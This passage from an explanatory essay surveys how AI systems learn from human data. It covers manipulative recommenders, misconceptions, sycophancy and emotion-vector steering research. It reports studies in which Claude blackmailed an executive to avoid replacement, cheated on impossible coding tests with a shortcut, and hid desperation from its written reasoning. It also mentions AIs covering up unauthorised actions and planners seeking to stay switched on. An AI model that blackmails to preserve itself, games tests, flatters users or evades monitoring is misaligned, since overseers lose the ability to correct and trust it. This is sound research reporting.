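where D is the squared distance between the video and the user's tastes, and E is the squared distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. The value to the user is 10 − 100 × D, compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks bring no enjoyment.

Two hypothetical videos show the conflict. The first has a D of 0.07 and an E of 0.70. The user finishes it 46% of the time, and its value is +3. The second fits the user's tastes less well, with a D of 0.124, but its tricks work better, with an E of 0.14. The user finishes it 77% of the time, and its value is −2.4. These figures are close to the simulation's averages for two programs that knew everything about the user. One always chose the video the user would prefer, and the other chose the video the user was most likely to finish.

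Gorman and Armstrong also tested programs that were optimized for finished videos but started with information about only the user's tastes or only the user's weaknesses. They were equally good at getting people to finish videos. At first, the program with information about tastes did the least harm, because it could attract the user only with videos that suited them, while the one with information about weaknesses did the most. The researchers conclude that information about people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous than information about their values does.

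That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the other work on inferring wishes. Evans and colleagues had to model temptation to recognise that a walker who ate doughnuts might prefer the cafe. A company that wanted to serve the reflective side of the user described by Kleinberg and colleagues would also have to learn which posts most tempt the impulsive side. It could use the same knowledge to lengthen visits.

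The simulation also suggests that withholding this knowledge would protect users only for a while. The program that was at first given only the user's tastes learned the user's weaknesses from which videos the user finished, and the value of its recommendations fell towards −2.4. The program that was at first given only the weaknesses learned the user's tastes, and its recommendations improved towards the same value. Of the programs tested, only the one whose goal was to choose what the user would prefer left the user better off than not watching.

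## Language models trained on human writing

A language model learns mainly from what people have written. This text reveals much more about them than the clicks, replies and viewing times that a social media feed learns from, but it is full of their mistakes, and pre-training teaches the model to predict those too. Suppose 70% of the web pages that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis say, falsely, that it does, and the rest say that it doesn't. A model that gives the false answer a probability of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.6, while one that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% gets 3.2, so training pushes the model towards the false answer.

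A language model can probably predict people's words better if it also represents their emotional states. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer words things differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant, using example answers and people's preferences between answers. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pre-training. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compare the model to an author writing a character in a novel. They cite Lu and others, who found that the usual assistant character combines character types from pre-training. If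 so, later training mostly selects from characters the model has already learned. Anthropic has proposed a theory called the persona selection model to help explain why AI training tends to produce human-like systems.

The formula that gave the odds of a rolling stop also describes this kind of selection. If the correct answer about knuckles gets 1 more in reward than the myth, and λ is 0.5, the model's share of correct answers rises from 30% to 76%. But if the judges believe the myth and give it 1 more in reward instead, the share falls from 30% to about 5%.

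### Popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how often language models repeat people's false beliefs. Its 817 questions cover health, law, finance, politics and other subjects, and each is one that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Many of the false answers were popular misconceptions.

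The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better at most language tasks. Lin and colleagues pointed out that this would be expected if the models learned the false answers from their training text. A small model may give a vague answer to the question about knuckles, while a larger one has learned what people usually say. They concluded that making models bigger was a less promising way to improve truthfulness than further training with an aim other than imitating web text.

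In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on demonstrations and preferences, gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better at them than GPT-3.5 after pre-training, but much better after training on people's preferences. The correct answers were presumably already in the pre-training text, and the later training made the model more likely to give them.

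Human preferences also introduce errors. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and researchers think this is partly why language models are prone to *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. A model can learn not to repeat the myth about knuckles and still agree with a user who is sure of it. Sofroniew and colleagues mention an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after widespread complaints about flattery.

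### Emotional behaviour

In February 2023 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. During a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft then limited conversations to five questions each. Nobody had designed the chatbot to do this, but the human writing used to train language models includes many declarations of love and many stories about machines that fall in love with people.

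At the time, outsiders could only guess at what had happened inside the model, but researchers have since found ways to look inside models. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the result an *emotion vector*. They can measure how strongly the vector is present when the model reads or writes other text, and they can *steer* the model by adding the vector to its activations or subtracting it.

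The vectors seem to track the meaning of a text and not just its wording. For example, when a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose from safe to dangerous changed how strongly some of the vectors were present.

Steering changed what the model did. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities, such as formatting data or being trusted with something important, and rated each activity on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average. On the usual version of the scale, that means an activity the model had chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the rating by 303 points.

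The largest effects came in a test for blackmail. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that a new system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. The table gives the results at moderate strength:

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
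| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding "happy" reduced blackmail, and so did adding "sad", so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts. The researchers had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. The percentages therefore don't indicate how often the released model would do it.

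Desperation also led to cheating. In seven programming tasks, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they added it. In one task, it had to add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. The numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps, so the model wrote code that checked only the first ten for this pattern and used a shortcut formula that would give wrong totals for most other lists.

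The model's written reasoning on that task did not look desperate, even with the "desperate" vector added. This is a problem for developers, who watch for bad behaviour partly by reading what models write as they work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason to monitor activations directly.

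Making a model kinder can cause problems too. Across the researchers' tests, the vectors that reduced harshness tended to increase sycophancy. In one example, a user told the model that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly.

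Most of this seems to come from pre-training. The vectors' strengths just before a reply in the pre-trained model correlated with their strengths after later training at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Later training moved the model towards brooding and reflective states and away from exuberant and spiteful ones. It also made the model less inclined to choose harmful activities, but otherwise changed its preferences little.

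*Do LLMs “Feel”?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, traces emotional expression to particular components of a model. The texts it uses contain no emotion words, so differences in the model's activations can't simply reflect those words. Soligo and others studied expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training to reduce such expressions.

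None of these experiments tested whether a model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues leave that question open. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a fictional character. The vectors in Claude respond to any character's emotions, not only the assistant's. Steering can't settle whose emotion a vector represents, because a concept that helps predict text will affect the text whoever the emotion belongs to. The paper argues that evidence for an emotion of the system's own would have to track the system's own history, in ways that human emotion concepts in the training text don't fully explain. Predicting blackmail, though, depends on how the vectors affect behaviour, not on whose emotion they represent.

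### Good behaviour in one kind of test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes the blackmail by Claude 4 models in such tests largely to a gap in their training. Nearly all the examples of good behaviour came from ordinary chats, but in the tests the model had tools and acted on its own. The researchers think that when training examples don't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, so it treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and does what an AI in such a story would do. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

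The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The researchers tried this and several alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged the results over tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
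| The same, but the AI is more likely to discuss its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The roughly 10,000 examples behind the 15% figure all showed an AI declining to do almost exactly what the tests tempt a model to do, yet about two thirds of the misbehaviour remained. Adding reasons to the examples removed most of the rest. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its examples were much less like the tests, since the user has the dilemma and the AI only discusses it.

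The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained it on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without such dilemmas.

Giving a model reasons along with examples might help it learn the intended rule. Suppose an example shows an AI that learns of an executive's affair from emails and doesn't use it as a threat. This fits the rule "don't threaten people to protect yourself", but it also fits "ignore secrets in emails". Thousands of similar examples fit both. An explanation of why the threat would be wrong fits the first rule much better, and that rule also applies where there are no emails.

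The reasons have to be good. Claude wrote the advice, then rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. This is still learning by copying, but the model copies text that another model wrote and carefully edited, which leaves less room for human lapses.

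Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model falls back on. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. A related method, Model Spec Midtraining, teaches a model the content of the document that describes how it should behave. Anthropic reports that this improves how later alignment training carries over to new situations.

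In December 2026 Lindsey took a less hopeful view of the company's efforts to shape Claude's character, writing that these efforts often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is compatible with the fall from 65% to 19%, which is a large effect in a setting that the training never mentioned but still leaves blackmail in about one run in five. Kutasov and colleagues also found a sign of narrowness. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. The researchers experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Lindsey also mentions more recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions that their instructions didn't allow.

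### Assuming that people are rational

Language models also need some representation of how people choose, which they can learn from what people write about each other. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of real choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would pick the gamble with the higher average payoff more consistently than they do.

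An assistant with this tendency would misread people in everyday matters too. Suppose somebody has kept their savings for years in an account that pays no interest. An assistant that assumes this was a sensible choice may conclude that they want quick access to the money, when they have just never got round to moving it. The same kind of misspecification led Steinhardt and Evans's simulated assistant to misjudge a procrastinator.

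Liu and colleagues also found that models and people infer much the same things from somebody else's choices. People overestimate each other's rationality as well, so a developer who checked an assistant's inferences against human judgements would find little wrong with them, even where the assistant and the people were both mistaken.

Later studies have found a similar tendency when models stand in for people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models in place of participants in business experiments, such as deciding how much stock to order. On average, the models' decisions were closer to optimal than people's. In one experiment, participants forecast a series of numbers, and the researchers measured how far they moved each forecast towards the latest number. In a stable series the best response is not to move at all, but people moved 59% of the way. In an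 unstable series the best response is to move 94% of the way, and people moved 89%. The models erred in the same directions but moved their forecasts less than people did in both series. This made them more rational than people in the stable series and less rational in the unstable one, so "too rational" only roughly describes how they differ from us.

Newer models often write out reasoning before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that this made their choices more consistent, and that without other instructions they chose whatever had the highest expected gain. If such a model predicts people by working out what it would choose itself, more reasoning could make its predictions worse. However, when the researchers induced an emotion, through the prompt or by steering, the reasoning models reproduced the direction of its effect on human choices better than other models did,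 so they can evidently represent a chooser who isn't purely rational. These experiments measured the models' own choices, so they don't show whether the newest models still predict that people will choose more rationally than they do.

### Whether a faithful copy would be safe

A short post titled *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a further concern about copying, which is that a good copy of a person's decisions might pursue goals of its own:

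1. People's decisions come partly from planning. A flexible model that learns to predict those decisions, and favours simple explanations, should end up with something close to the planning process behind them.
2. It won't learn exactly the right process.
3. The result may therefore be a system that plans towards somewhat different goals from the person's, which could be dangerous.

In the post's example, the person plans only a limited time ahead, and the copy learns to plan without that limit. Say a manager considers only the next 30 days. A project that takes 50 hours of work now and saves one hour a day afterwards is worthwhile to a planner with no limit but not to the manager. If the recordings contain only decisions whose effects are over within a month, the two planners behave identically in all of them. They differ when something pays off only in the long run, such as staying switched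 on or gaining control of more resources, which help with almost any long-term goal.

Someone who favours imitation can reply that a close copy of a person is still safer than a system that maximises a guessed reward. Suppose the copy never takes any action more than twice as often as the person would. If the person does something disastrous once in 100,000 decisions, the copy does so at most twice in 100,000. But if one plan in a million is disastrous and has the highest guessed reward, a maximiser picks it every time, however unlikely a person would be to choose it.

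This is a good argument for close copies, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a copy is close in this sense. Suppose a clone is perfect except that it gives a probability of 0.001 to an action the person never takes. Its average penalty rises by only about 0.001, which a developer could easily overlook, yet over a million decisions it would take that action about a thousand times. The manager's copy is even harder to catch, because it matches the recordings exactly and behaves differently only when the stakes are long-term. If the post is right about what that copy has learned, the copy itself maximises a guessed reward, and the reply no longer distinguishes copying people from inferring what they want.

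A language model also copies many writers, including novelists who invent blackmailers, so a faithful continuation of a story isn't necessarily what a decent person would do in real life. If Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is right, the blackmail in their tests could have happened without any mistake in copying.

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. Claude was trained mainly to predict text, and it developed representations of emotions that help produce its own behaviour as well as describe other people's. This suggests that a model can learn part of what produces human decisions by predicting their results. But a representation of desperation falls far short of a planner with lasting goals, and the experiments with emotion vectors didn't test for one.

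The post leaves open how much the problem matters. It notes that small mistakes in copying a planner may be harmless, and that people often act on information the model doesn't have, in which case the model may learn something quite unlike their planning. Developers could also avoid this danger by choosing a kind of model that can't plan, but such a model would be a poor copy of anyone whose work involves planning.
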